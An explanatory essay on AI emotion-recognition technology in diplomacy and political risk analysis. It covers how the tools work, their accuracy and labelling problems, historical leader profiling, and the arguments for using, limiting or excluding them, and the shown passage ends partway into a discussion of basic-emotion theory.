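# AI emotion recognition in diplomacy and political risk analysis: accuracy, bias and the case for exclusion

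## How emotion-recognition systems work and what analysts would use them for

Emotion-recognition systems are programs that infer what a person feels or intends from biometric data, which are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as facial images and voice recordings. Market researchers use them to gauge how viewers react to advertisements, and university laboratories give versions away. Political scientists now use the same kind of software to analyse politicians. Diplomats, intelligence analysts and political risk firms, which advise investors on how political events may hurt them, could also use it, but whether they should is disputed.

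Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry wants to know how angry a head of government was during a televised speech about a border. The analyst uploads the recording, and a few minutes later the software returns a chart with one line per emotion and an average anger score of 0.31 for the whole speech.

In *The Face of Populism*, Major and Tomašević (2024) used a free software package to score emotion in 220 YouTube videos, 77 hours in all, of 44 party leaders from 15 countries. They wanted to know whether populist leaders show more negative emotion than others, and the populists did score higher on average. Among the Japanese politicians, former prime minister Shinzo Abe's speeches averaged 0.58 for negative emotion, and those of Natsuo Yamaguchi, who led a smaller party, averaged 0.30.

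### From a video frame to a score

Most facial tools treat a video as a series of still images. Major and Tomašević took 300 evenly spaced frames from each video, or about one every four seconds for a video of average length (21 minutes). A detector then searches each frame for faces and draws a box around each one. Where it found several people, the researchers checked by hand which box held the politician. The software also aligns the face, because speakers rarely look straight into the camera.

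The next step differs between tools. Some detect action units, the individual muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, such as a raised brow, and rate each one as present or absent or on a scale from 0 to 5. An analyst can check these ratings by eye. Someone still has to supply the rules that link action units to emotions, such as a lowered brow to "anger", and similar combinations of movements can express more than one emotion.

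Other tools, including Major and Tomašević's package, skip the muscles and use a neural network trained on labelled photographs to predict emotions directly from the pixels. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that reports both action units and emotions. It locates landmark points around the eyes, mouth and jaw, combines them with general features of the image, and passes the result to separate modules for action units, gaze and one of eight emotions. Because the software computes the emotion label and the action units in parallel from the same picture, an analyst who sees "brow lowered" next to "anger" might mistakenly take one as support for the other.

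For each frame, Major and Tomašević's network returned seven scores: angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise and neutral. Each score is a share of the total, so 0.31 for anger means that 31% went to that label. It doesn't measure how strong the anger was, and it can rise simply because "neutral" fell. The network also has no label for "none of these", so it has to divide the total among the same seven labels even when someone is squinting into the sun or pausing to find a word.

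The last step combines the results from each frame. In *Beyond Questionnaires* (2025), a study of social anxiety, researchers summarized each action unit by its mean, median, maximum, standard deviation and several other statistics over the whole video. The choice of statistic can change the result. If a leader scores 0.9 for anger in five frames of a 300-frame speech and 0.05 in the rest, the mean is 0.06 and the maximum is 0.9, and an analyst could honestly report either. Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, found no well-established standard for this step.

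Newer software can classify whole clips, which preserves the movement between frames. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) offers this in a free toolkit with eleven functions. The paper compares the toolkit with nine other tools, including commercial products such as FaceReader, and lists clip classification for none of them. The toolkit also estimates pain, severity of depression and personality from the face.

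### The voice, and models that take in everything

Voice tools start by measuring the sound of speech. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) groups the classic measurements. Pitch, loudness and duration describe how the speaker delivers a sentence, while voice quality includes jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists speech rate alongside pitch and intensity as a standard measure. Many researchers begin with eGeMAPS, a set of 88 such measures chosen by expert consensus, which *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) still uses as a baseline. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of values go with which emotion label.

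Most speech emotion recognition now uses large pre-trained models. They learn general patterns of speech from very large collections of recordings, and researchers then adapt them to emotion with a much smaller labelled set. These models perform better than systems based on measured features such as pitch, but they are harder to interpret. An analyst can check whether a speaker's pitch rose but can learn little from the internal values of a neural network. No one has found a set of acoustic features that works best everywhere. According to *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), voices vary too much with the speaker, the words and the speaking rate.

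General-purpose AI models that accept video and sound can now do both jobs. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2025) gave a model a clip from a parliamentary debate and a plain-English instruction that defined emotional arousal and asked for a score from 1 to 9. To get a finer score than a whole number, Licht averaged the points on the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model assigned a probability of one half to 6 and one half to 7, the score would be 6.5. The method needs no training data and, with a commercial model, no special hardware. However, it is hard to trace which cue in the video produced the score, and a vendor may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the analysis.

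Other researchers have built tests for the same use. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models, including GPT-5.4, score people's expression of emotion, and *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) covers recordings where the face or sound is degraded or missing. A foreign ministry can therefore refuse to buy any emotion-recognition product and still have staff who get emotion readings from an ordinary AI assistant.

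### Categories, scales and plain words

Many systems place a feeling on continuous scales rather than in a category such as anger, fear or happiness. The most common scales are valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated), and some systems add dominance (submission to control). Li illustrates the advantage with hot and cold anger. Both are unpleasant and dominant, but hot anger is high in arousal and cold anger is low. A category system labels both as anger, although a diplomat would presumably respond to them differently.

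Unlike emotion recognition, sentiment analysis infers attitude from written words alone, without using faces or voices. Ministries can use it to monitor the press and social media. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes the two, because its definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

Licht draws on data from Christopher Cochrane's team, which had one group of people rate segments of Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons from transcripts and another group rate them from video. Over 627 segments, the two sets of ratings agreed well on sentiment, with a correlation of 0.711 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The correlation for arousal, or emotional intensity, was only 0.119. An analyst can therefore mostly tell from a transcript whether a speech was hostile, but its intensity comes through almost only in the delivery. If biometric tools can give political analysts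 anything that transcripts can't, it is probably information about intensity.

In practice, many voice systems also transcribe the speech and use the words, and a general-purpose model given a video has access to the words, the voice and the face together. Its judgement of a facial expression may therefore depend a good deal on what was said.

### Who decides that a face is angry

Researchers train and test all these tools on labelled examples. They call the labels "ground truth", though the labels only record how people judged the examples. MSP-Podcast is the largest collection of emotional speech, according to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026). At least five workers listen to each of its podcast clips, rate it on scales from 1 to 7 and pick an emotion. Their ratings are then averaged. Clips with no clear majority for one emotion get the label "mixed". The researchers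 in that study dropped these clips and the ones workers had marked "other", so they did not test on the ambiguous cases.

The photographs behind Major and Tomašević's network come from FER2013, a less well documented dataset. Its creators searched Google Images for words such as "enraged" and "blissful" and had people label the results, but did not report how many people did the labelling or what procedure they followed. In speech research, the bigger worry is that the emotions are often acted. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 papers and finds that 64% used at least one of six popular datasets, four of which consist of acted emotion. Even careful labels are noisy. For one widely used set of acted recordings, with ten raters per clip, Licht attributes 26% of the variation in the averaged ratings to rater noise.

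None of these raters knows what the speaker felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) measured the gap using recordings of people who rated their own state straight after giving a monologue. It used a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly and near 0 when they do not agree at all. For arousal, a voice model trained on outside raters' scores reached 0.48 against outside raters' scores but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Most of the models did better on valence, at roughly 0.3.

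The problem lies more in the labels than in the model, since the raters' arousal scores did not agree with the speakers' either. When speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Actors in another dataset, who rated themselves later while watching their recordings, also agreed much more closely with outside raters, but by then they too were judging as observers.

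So the analyst's score of 0.31 is at best an estimate of the extent to which viewers would call this face angry. It has some use for judging how the speech will look to a domestic audience. It is indirect evidence of the leader's state of mind, and psychologists disagree about how strongly expression is linked to feeling.

### What an accuracy figure hides

Vendors and researchers often report accuracy, the share of all answers that match the labels. An invented example shows why this can mislead. Raters go through 1,000 frames of a speech and label 20 of them angry. The base rate, or how common anger is before anyone applies the tool, is therefore 2%. The tool flags 16 of the 20 angry frames. It also flags 98 of the other 980, and these are false positives, reports of anger where there was none.

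| | Labelled angry | Labelled not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags anger | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Tool does not flag | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 898 of 1,000 frames correctly, an accuracy of about 90%, but a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The tool finds 80% of the angry frames. However, only 16 of the 114 frames it flags are actually angry, so an analyst who checks each flagged moment will find no anger about six times out of seven.

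The low base rate of anger is the main reason so many of the tool's flags are wrong. In footage of a shouting match where half the frames show anger, 89% of the same tool's flags would be right. Heads of government reading from prepared texts seldom show anger, and the rare moments when they do are usually the ones that interest analysts.

For this reason many researchers report F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found and is low if either is low. In the invented speech, F1 is 0.24 out of 1. The best of the seven general-purpose models in *Face Is Not All You Need* scored 46.61 out of 100 on deliberately difficult recordings. Major and Tomašević compared their tool with five people who sorted 514 frames into positive, negative and neutral. The tool agreed with them 53 to 60% of the time, while random guessing among three equally common options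 would give 33%.

Counts of right and wrong forecasts from real diplomatic work are scarce. Stanzel and Voelsen (2022) published one in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, for a program they built in consultation with the German Foreign Office to forecast which states would change their vote on a UN cybercrime resolution. The program used voting records and facts such as regime type, not faces or voices. After they removed three implausible names, 34 forecast changes remained, of which 21 (62%) were right and 13 wrong. The program missed 19 other changes. Its overall accuracy was 83%, compared with 79% for forecasting "no change" for every state.

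### What diplomats and risk analysts would want

Stanzel and Voelsen name three things that shape a negotiation, which are the power of the states, their strategies and the personalities of the negotiators. They write that joy, anger, embarrassment and lying can play an unexpectedly large part. At present diplomats mostly share their impressions of negotiators informally, and some governments probably ask their intelligence services for a profile for important talks. For negotiators who appear in the media, software could create a profile automatically from video and audio recordings.

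The two authors doubted that the result would be very useful. A finding such as "interested in classical culture" would help nobody, and a more useful one, such as "prone to outbursts of rage", is the sort that a handful of unrepresentative clips can produce. They wanted a debate on whether such profiling is lawful and morally acceptable. In 2022 they had no reliable evidence that anyone was using AI systematically in negotiations.

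A negotiator most wants to know a counterpart's resolve, such as whether they would walk out over a fishing clause. A risk firm whose clients hold a country's bonds wants to know whether the finance minister is sincere in promising to keep paying its debts. Both would like to know about stress, because a government under more strain than it admits may give way or lash out.

Current tools do not report resolve or sincerity. Even the eleven functions that Wu and colleagues offer include neither. Stress comes closest, since about 8% of the papers in Wong and colleagues' survey studied it, some using recordings of people in situations such as operating a helicopter. An analyst who reads "anger, 0.31" as "will not compromise" is therefore adding their own inference.

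### Profiling leaders before AI

Governments took that step long before they had software for it. The Pentagon paid for years of research on how foreign leaders move, and the reports on Vladimir Putin are the best-documented case. Brenda Connors of the US Naval War College led the project, named Body Leads. The Durango Herald reported that the Office of Net Assessment, an internal Pentagon think tank, had backed Connors since 1996. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Studies Body Language of Putin and Others to Guide Policy Decisions* put the spending at about $300,000 a year.

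The method, movement pattern analysis, goes back to Rudolf Laban, a Hungarian dance instructor who developed it in Britain in the 1940s, and to his pupil Warren Lamb, a management consultant. Practitioners watch how one body movement leads into the next and infer how the person makes decisions. Lamb thought each person's pattern was as individual as DNA. Connors's team began with the first television footage of Putin as Russia's new president, on 1 January 2000.

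USA TODAY later obtained two of the reports through a freedom of information request, and WHAS11 carried its account. In the 2008 report, Connors attributed Putin's way of moving to a neurological injury early in life, and theorised that he had Asperger's syndrome and that it affected "all of his decisions". The report conceded that nobody could prove this without a brain scan. According to The Moscow Times, Stephen Porges, a psychiatry professor whose work the report cited, distanced himself from the diagnosis and said he had never seen the finished text. The report has the same weakness as emotion-recognition software. Both use footage of outward behaviour to make claims about the inner person, with no independent measurement to connect the two.

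The project's advice was modest by comparison. In a 2011 study, Connors wrote that Putin keeps going back over his information, and suggested that American officials bring "meaty policy research and white papers" and not expect him to make decisions in public. Connors called Dmitry Medvedev, then president, an "Action Man" who would respond better to priorities with a timeline. Porges had recommended quiet settings for meetings with Putin. An experienced ambassador might have given the same advice without analysing either leader's gait. The Pentagon said that the research had not reached the defence secretary and had not guided policy during the Crimean crisis of 2014, and USA TODAY could not establish whether any official had acted on it.

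## The case for use, the case for limits and the case for exclusion

Connors's project was based on the belief, common among diplomats, that a leader's manner reveals things their words conceal. People who accept this still disagree about emotion-recognition software. Some would let analysts use it on foreign leaders as they use any other source. Others would allow its output only as a prompt for a person to look again, and others would keep it out of diplomacy altogether.

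Few people have argued for or against using AI emotion recognition in diplomacy or political risk analysis. Scholars of diplomacy have mostly written about human observers, and critics of the software have mostly written about its use by police forces, employers and schools. Anyone who defends one of the three positions has to draw on these related debates, so it matters who was writing about which setting.

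### What diplomats read in one another

The case for use starts from the fact that diplomats already rely on emotional cues. *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy*, by the international relations scholar Seanon Wong (2016), gives the fullest account of why. The article is about communication between people in a room and does not advocate software. The closest it comes is a footnote about studies of foreign leaders' body movements that the Russian, Israeli and US governments had recently paid for.

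Wong starts from the problem that negotiators gain both by revealing what they want, because the other side can then offer it, and by lying about it. Each side knows this, so neither should believe much of what it hears. Structural realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, conclude that no one can observe intentions and that states judge each other by strength. Rationalists hold that a claim is credible only if making it carries a risk or sacrifice, as when a leader issues a threat in public and would lose support at home for backing down. Neither theory easily explains why governments keep sending people to meet in private.

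Wong's answer draws on appraisal theory, the view that emotions follow from how a person judges a situation. When something blocks a person's goal, they feel anger if they blame someone else, guilt if they blame themselves and sorrow if they blame circumstances. Fear comes from an unpleasant and uncertain prospect that the person doesn't feel able to cope with. An observer can therefore infer the judgment from the emotion. For example, if a negotiator stays calm through two days of talks on tariffs and then turns angry at a clause on fishing rights, the other side can infer that the clause blocks something the negotiator wants and that the negotiator blames them for it.

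Wong cites laboratory experiments that fit this account. Van Kleef and colleagues found that people concede more to an angry opponent because they take the anger to mean that the opponent won't settle for less. Pietroni and colleagues had people bargain over two issues without telling them that each side cared more about a different one. Repeated anger over one issue and contentment over the other let them work out these priorities and reach a deal that suited both sides.

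Diplomats can also fake emotions. Wong replies that emotional displays are partly involuntary, so they reveal some information even when people try to hide it, and that people caught faking face consequences. In an experiment by Côté and colleagues, participants who faced faked anger trusted the other side less and held their position, while those who faced an actor who had worked up real anger were more likely to concede.

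Wong argues that even a deliberate display of emotion can carry meaning because diplomats follow display rules, the social norms about which emotions to show, hide or exaggerate, and when. Their main rule is composure, so a breach stands out. In May 1991 James Baker, the US secretary of state, learned in Damascus that President Hafez Assad of Syria meant to go back on two compromises. Baker had sat patiently through four earlier meetings, but this time he slammed a portfolio shut and announced that he was leaving. He later recalled that Assad seemed slightly defensive for the first time.

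A change from someone's usual manner can persuade in the other direction too. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, almost daily, and some of their meetings had ended in shouting. But on 27 October 1962, Kennedy was nervous and upset and did not pick fights. Dobrynin cabled Moscow, "I've never seen him like this before." Wong thinks this change helped convince the Soviet leadership that Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was sincere.

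The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. Wong calls the cases a "plausibility probe" and warns that Dobrynin and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, may have wanted to portray the Americans as the more anxious side. Kennedy's memoir does not describe the exchange.

Another of Wong's cases arguably supports the opposite conclusion. In September 1898, British and French troops faced each other on the upper Nile in the Fashoda Crisis. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, sensed that the British ambassador, Edmund Monson, was carrying a written ultimatum and heatedly declared that France would go to war before it accepted such an insult. Monson reported to London that Delcassé was not bluffing. Wong counts this as a successful reading of resolve, but Britain prevailed without a war, and Delcassé had an obvious reason to exaggerate his resolve. The episode is good evidence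 that an experienced ambassador relied on an emotional display, but much weaker evidence that he read it correctly.

### From the ambassador's eye to software

If emotional cues carry information and diplomats use them, a supporter of the software can ask how well people read them unaided, and nobody really knows. Wong quotes a passage from Baker's memoirs in which a Syrian minister warned Assad that Baker was "really angry". Assad, who was in the same meeting, seemed puzzled and asked why. Manuals of diplomacy have praised the ability to read faces for three centuries, and a 1972 study found that high-performing American diplomats recognised emotions better than their average colleagues. Yet Wong knew of no systematic test of whether diplomats are unusually good at reading emotions.

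Analysts at home also have limits. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) describes intelligence analysts who are short of time and data and attached to their existing ideas about how the world works. They may misjudge a source's credibility, or leave out relevant data because they don't know it exists. The paper is about warnings of wars and coups, not faces, but the same limits apply to analysts who read faces. One person can watch only a handful of speeches closely, while software can apply one procedure to every recording, as Major and Tomašević did with 77 hours of video. It will also return the same score for the same clip next year if nobody has changed the program. This makes the readings consistent, but not necessarily accurate.

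Wong's argument also suggests a more modest use, which Wong does not propose. If departures from someone's usual manner are what matter, an observer needs a record of that manner. Dobrynin had one from many meetings. A desk officer who has never met a foreign minister does not, but software could compute one from ten years of press conferences and flag days when the minister departs from it. This depends less on psychological theory, since the claim is only that something changed. Comparing a face with its own past scores also cancels out constant errors, such as a tool's tendency to score that face as slightly angry.

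Supporters can also argue that other states will not wait to adopt emotion recognition. Stanzel and Voelsen expect the governments that make the best use of machine learning to gain an advantage in negotiations, and Balakrishnan and colleagues want ministries to weigh the drawbacks of adopting new systems against the drawbacks of going without them. Both works discuss AI in general rather than emotion recognition in particular.

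The case for use is weakest when it extends an argument about face-to-face meetings to recordings. Wong argues that meeting in person matters because impersonal channels lose or distort expressions of intention, and a televised speech is an impersonal channel. In a meeting, a negotiator gets angry at a particular proposal, and the other side can test that anger with the next question. On television, a leader is often reading a prepared text to voters. Recordings of the talks themselves fit Wong's theory best, but they are also the ones the other delegation would most object to anyone analysing.

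### Use as a prompt for human judgement

People who work on AI in negotiation mostly take a middle position. In February 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard presented MOVE 37, a project on AI tools for diplomats, at a conference in India. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), the panel agreed that human authority must stay central. Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, said deliberate misrepresentation by the parties was one of the main technical difficulties. Another panelist, Nandita Balakrishnan, wanted officials to treat AI output as a data point that a person must explain and answer for.

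Balakrishnan and colleagues had taken the same position a year earlier, arguing that analysts should compare the outputs of several models and not pass any of them on as finished intelligence. Part of their reason was that individuals' intentions can be random, impulsive or opportunistic, and are hard to work out even with good classified information. This applies especially to leaders.

The panel mainly had uses other than emotion recognition in mind. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, described negotiations among 193 countries over a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which drew 55,000 comments, and said that AI could have helped to map where each country stood. A negotiator who doubts such a map can check it against the comments, but nobody can check an anger score this way, because the only evidence of what a leader felt is the face and voice that the software has already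 processed. Applying the panel's principle to emotion recognition therefore requires stricter rules than applying it to documents.

Some of those rules exist in outline. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) discusses guidelines that Andrew McStay and Pamila Pavliscak wrote for companies in 2019. Under these guidelines, developers should accept that a physical display is only one facet of emotion, that past expression doesn't always predict future feeling, and that there is no worldwide agreement on what emotion is. Stanzel and Voelsen, writing about diplomacy, argue that ministries should measure an AI system's added value separately for each use and settle questions of human control at the start. They write that people must still weigh a system's output against practical experience, because AI has no political judgement.

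A foreign ministry that followed this advice might test a tool on recordings like those it means to analyse, with the same language, camera set-up and kind of speaker, and use it only on such recordings. The software would only suggest moments worth watching. If it flagged the fourteenth minute of a speech, for example, the analyst would watch that minute and move on if the cause was a heckler in the hall. If the moment did look odd, the analyst would write down what happened and what the speaker was talking about, and leave the score out of the briefing. About six in seven flags were wrong in the invented speech described earlier, but when a person checks every flag, a false one wastes a minute of that person's time.

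This arrangement depends on the analyst continuing to check. Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, warned the same panel about users who stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Because people tend to stop checking a system that is right most of the time, a better tool can receive less scrutiny. Scott also reported a survey of 5,000 public servants in which more than 90% saw great possibilities for AI in the public sector, but only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks.

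### The argument for exclusion

Advocates of exclusion doubt that any such arrangement would hold. Applied to diplomacy, their argument has five premises:

1. Expressions of the face and voice are weak evidence of what a person feels.
2. Emotion-recognition systems misread expressions, and do so more often for some groups of people than for others.
3. Leaders and negotiators manage what they show, so their expressions are weaker evidence still.
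4. A wrong reading can harden a government's position or escalate a dispute, and people seldom discover that it was wrong.
5. Testing, human review and other safeguards do not repair these faults.

Therefore diplomats, intelligence analysts and political risk firms should not use these systems on foreign leaders and negotiators.

The claims that expressions are weak evidence and that software misreads them come from a wider campaign. The *2019 AI Now Report*, by researchers at New York University's AI Now Institute, made a ban on "affect recognition" in important decisions its first recommendation to regulators, and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. It called the technology's scientific foundations contested, and its examples were job interviews, insurance prices, performance at school and assessments of patients' pain.

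Kate Crawford, the first author of that report, made the scientific case to a wider public. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, Crawford (2021) traces the technology back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who went to Papua New Guinea in 1967 to test a theory of emotional expression on people with little contact with the outside world. Crawford argues that there is no good evidence that facial expressions reveal feelings. Wong relies on Ekman for the claims that emotions are universal and that brief "micro expressions" betray concealed ones, so Crawford's criticism also applies to part of the argument for human reading. OpenGlobalRights' *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies* reports Crawford's comparison of emotion detection with the polygraph, another unreliable instrument that does harm when officials use it.

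ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, went further than AI Now and called for a ban on the design, development, deployment, sale and transfer of the technology. Its report *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) covers the technology's use in China by police, in cars and in schools. ARTICLE 19 disputes that facial expressions are universal, that they reveal emotional states to observers, and that the resulting inferences are reliable enough to base decisions on. It argues that better engineering won't help because the technology's foundations are pseudoscientific. It also defines emotion recognition broadly enough to include typed words, so its ban could cover the sentiment analysis that ministries run on the foreign press, which most critics of face and voice software do not address.

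None of these campaigners wrote about diplomacy. Stark and Hoey come slightly closer, since they list national security among the sectors where the technology is growing, but they too were writing about AI systems in general. The premise that leaders manage the emotions they show comes more from scholars of diplomacy. A foreign minister may have speechwriters and media coaches, unlike pupils or drivers.

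#### Weak evidence and unknown direction

Weak evidence can still be useful, and analysts work with rumours every day. An advocate of exclusion therefore has to show that the tool's output is unusable as well as weak, and a calculation with invented numbers supplies the argument. Suppose a minister threatens to walk out of talks, and an analyst thinks from past conduct that there is a 30% chance the threat is real. A tool then reports anger. If it reports anger for 60% of real threats and 45% of bluffs, the chance that this threat is real rises to 36% (0.18 out of 0.495).

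But a bluffer has good reason to act angry. If the tool reports anger for 45% of real threats and 60% of bluffs, the same reading lowers the chance that the threat is real to 24%. An analyst will hardly ever have these two percentages for a particular minister, and without them can't tell whether a reading of anger should raise or lower the estimate. Rumours at least tend to come from someone whose record and motives the analyst can look into.

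Stark and Hoey also warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship that holds across a group also holds for each member. Lowered brows might go with anger on average across thousands of people but mean concentration in one prime minister. Diplomats nearly always ask about one person, and Stark and Hoey call attempts to predict the emotional states of particular people "always suspect".

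#### Errors that nobody notices

A wrong reading would do harm through the decisions that follow it. A ministry might conclude from a calm face that the other side is bluffing and refuse a concession, causing the talks to collapse. Officials could then take the collapse as proof that the other side never wanted a deal, and nobody would recheck the reading. Wong accepts that misreading intentions has far worse consequences for diplomats than for volunteers in a laboratory. The premise still rests on this kind of reasoning, not on a documented case of harm caused by the software.

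The claim that such errors go undiscovered resembles an argument from civil liberties advocates. Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19 and Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights network EDRi wrote, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, that people can't disprove what an emotion-recognition system reports about them because the authorities simply declare it true. They had migrants, employees and suspects in mind. A foreign leader is in a worse position in one respect, because the leader usually won't know the reading exists. The government that ordered it will rarely learn what the leader felt, so it can't correct the tool or lose confidence in it.

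#### Whether safeguards help

The arguments so far are compatible with a rule that analysts should use the software cautiously. The case for exclusion differs from the case for limits in claiming that safeguards don't help, which is the hardest claim to establish. Stark and Hoey write that safeguards on the use of emotion recognition are necessary but "not sufficient". They argue that if the science can't support what the developers claim, the systems may be flawed beyond rescue, whatever the safeguards. They don't demand a ban, but they want oversight bodies to scrutinise every such system, and they ask whether it is ever ethical to release one to the public.

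In a ministry, the argument would be roughly that the analyst who reviews a flagged moment has no better access to the leader's feelings than the software has, and already knows that a machine has labelled the clip "anger". Someone who starts with that label will often find something to support it. Running several tools does not help much if they learned from similar labels and analyse the same footage, because they may all make the same mistake. Balakrishnan and colleagues' advice to triangulate works best when the other sources are of a different kind, such as intercepted messages or troop movements. If an analyst has those, the anger score may add little.

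Defenders of limited use can fairly reply that the same objections apply to Monson. No one had tested the ambassador's ability to read Delcassé's emotions, and London had no way to check the result. If untested reading of emotion is too dangerous for diplomacy, they argue, the ban should also cover ambassadors.

Some critics would accept part of this. Marda and Jakubowska also object to a programme that used no software, in which from 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security taught airport officers to spot deception, stress and fear in travellers. They cite its risk of racial profiling and doubts about its scientific basis, and note that the government's own auditors called for curtailing its funds. Airports differ from diplomacy because officers there screen large numbers of strangers, but the example shows that the objection is to turning intuition into an official procedure. A reader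 can discount an ambassador's impression because it reaches the capital under the ambassador's name, with the conversation around it, whereas a score of 0.31 looks like a measurement. One flawed product could also mislead many governments in the same way at once, while ambassadors make different mistakes.

### The objection to tools that work

All five premises concern error, and a tool that made no errors would refute most of them. A separate objection, which does not depend on error, is that inferring a person's inner state from their body without their knowledge is an intrusion, and that the result helps others manipulate them.

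The best-known official call for exclusion came in June 2021, when the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint view on the first draft of the EU's AI Act. The Board brings together the national regulators, and the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) describes the use of AI to infer a person's emotions as "highly undesirable" and calls for a prohibition, with exceptions for specified health and research purposes.

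The two bodies combined the argument from error with the argument from rights. They called for a ban on AI systems whose scientific validity is unproven, giving the polygraph as an example, and on those that directly conflict with essential EU values. They also wrote that having a computer classify a person's future behaviour independently of their free will offends human dignity. That passage was about police predictions of crime, but a forecast that a prime minister "will fold under pressure" is the same kind of prediction.

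The opinion did not discuss diplomacy. Its exception for research seems to leave room for studies like Major and Tomašević's, but it does not clearly let a ministry reuse the results in negotiations. The authorities tied the exception to purpose limitation, which restricts the use of personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The legislators adopted a narrower ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the final Act prohibits emotion inference only in workplaces and education and classifies other uses as high-risk, which means the systems must meet set requirements.

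Marda and Jakubowska state the rights argument most directly. They write that, even apart from its scientific flaws, emotion recognition undermines human dignity because it sorts people into arbitrary categories that touch the most intimate parts of their lives, and needs constant surveillance to do so. ARTICLE 19 argues that the technology also threatens freedom of expression, the right to protest and the right against self-incrimination. The organisation found Chinese companies hinting to police that their products could bypass the legal protections that let suspects stay silent.

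Critics also object that emotion recognition can be used to manipulate people. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, sees possible benefits in public health and commerce but warns that the same systems can help governments suppress dissidents and campaigns manipulate voters. A similar risk arises in negotiation, where bargainers protect themselves by hiding the worst terms they would accept. Experiments that Wong cites suggest that emotions reveal those terms. A tool that read emotions accurately would give one side the other's limit without its consent. Ramos told the Belfer panel that AI for diplomacy should open space for human understanding and should not help one negotiator beat another.

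It is less clear how far any of this protects a head of government. Leaders choose public life, act for a state and expect foreign services to study them. Governments also intercept each other's messages, which looks more intrusive than analysing a broadcast. Anyone who accepts espionage between states will need a reason to object to the use of emotion recognition on broadcast footage of leaders.

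One possible reason for exclusion is that a program may infer details about a person's health. Connors's team used footage of Vladimir Putin to speculate about a neurological condition, and some current toolkits estimate depression from the face. Information about a leader's health concerns the person rather than the state, and it can follow them long after they leave office. The objection is stronger for junior officials and interpreters who appear in recordings, because they have not sought public attention and have little power to respond.

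Covertly reading emotions could also damage diplomacy itself. Wong argues that emotional displays work as signals because diplomats use them sparingly and value a reputation for sincerity. Negotiators who suspected that software was scoring every meeting would have reason to hide their emotions or rehearse them, and either response would make their displays unreliable as signals. Wong does not draw this conclusion about software. Stanzel and Voelsen leave open whether, even if profiling were legal, the diplomatic practice it might lead to would be desirable.

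### Where the three views part

Much of the dispute is factual. Supporters and critics agree that the software produces readings, but disagree about whether analysts can learn anything from them about a particular leader that they couldn't learn from the transcript and an experienced observer. If the tools predicted what governments do better than the written record alone, the argument about unknown direction would lose most of its force. If they showed no such gain even under favourable conditions, there would be little use worth permitting even under limits, since following up unhelpful readings wastes time.

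The cases for limits and for exclusion also differ on whether officials can learn to give a score the small weight it deserves. The case for exclusion depends on the assumption that they can't, at least under time pressure and with a minister waiting. This is an empirical question about ministries, and the accuracy of the software does not settle it. A very accurate tool might even make matters worse, for the reason Scott gave.

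Whether to judge the software by comparison with humans is partly a moral question. Supporters want to compare it with ambassadors, who tire, misjudge and sometimes fail to notice that someone is angry. Critics want proof that it works before anyone relies on it, and see human error as no reason to add another source of error. There is little evidence on how well diplomats read faces, so whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose the argument.

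The remaining moral question is whether leaders and negotiators keep any claim to privacy over feelings they show in public but have not put into words. Better data will not answer it, and people who think they do keep such a claim will object more strongly as the tools improve.

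## Whether a face or voice shows what a person feels

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much faces and voices reveal, which partly determines how much privacy leaders stand to lose. Much of the argument is about whether expressions are the same all over the world, but an analyst needs to know how likely it is that a particular person making a face has the feeling that usually goes with it. Expressions could be universal and still be poor evidence about an individual, just as people everywhere cough, but a cough alone does not tell a doctor which illness a patient has.

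### The basic-emotion view and its rivals

Paul Ekman, the psychologist to whom Crawford traced emotion-recognition technology, argued that all humans share a few basic emotions, each with its own facial signal. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In anger, for example, people lower their brows and draw them together, raise the upper eyelids and tighten the lips. Ekman's followers treat this face as a prototype and expect real expressions to vary around it. If an angry person smiles, Ekman's followers look for a cause other than the anger itself, such as politeness or an effort to hide the feeling.

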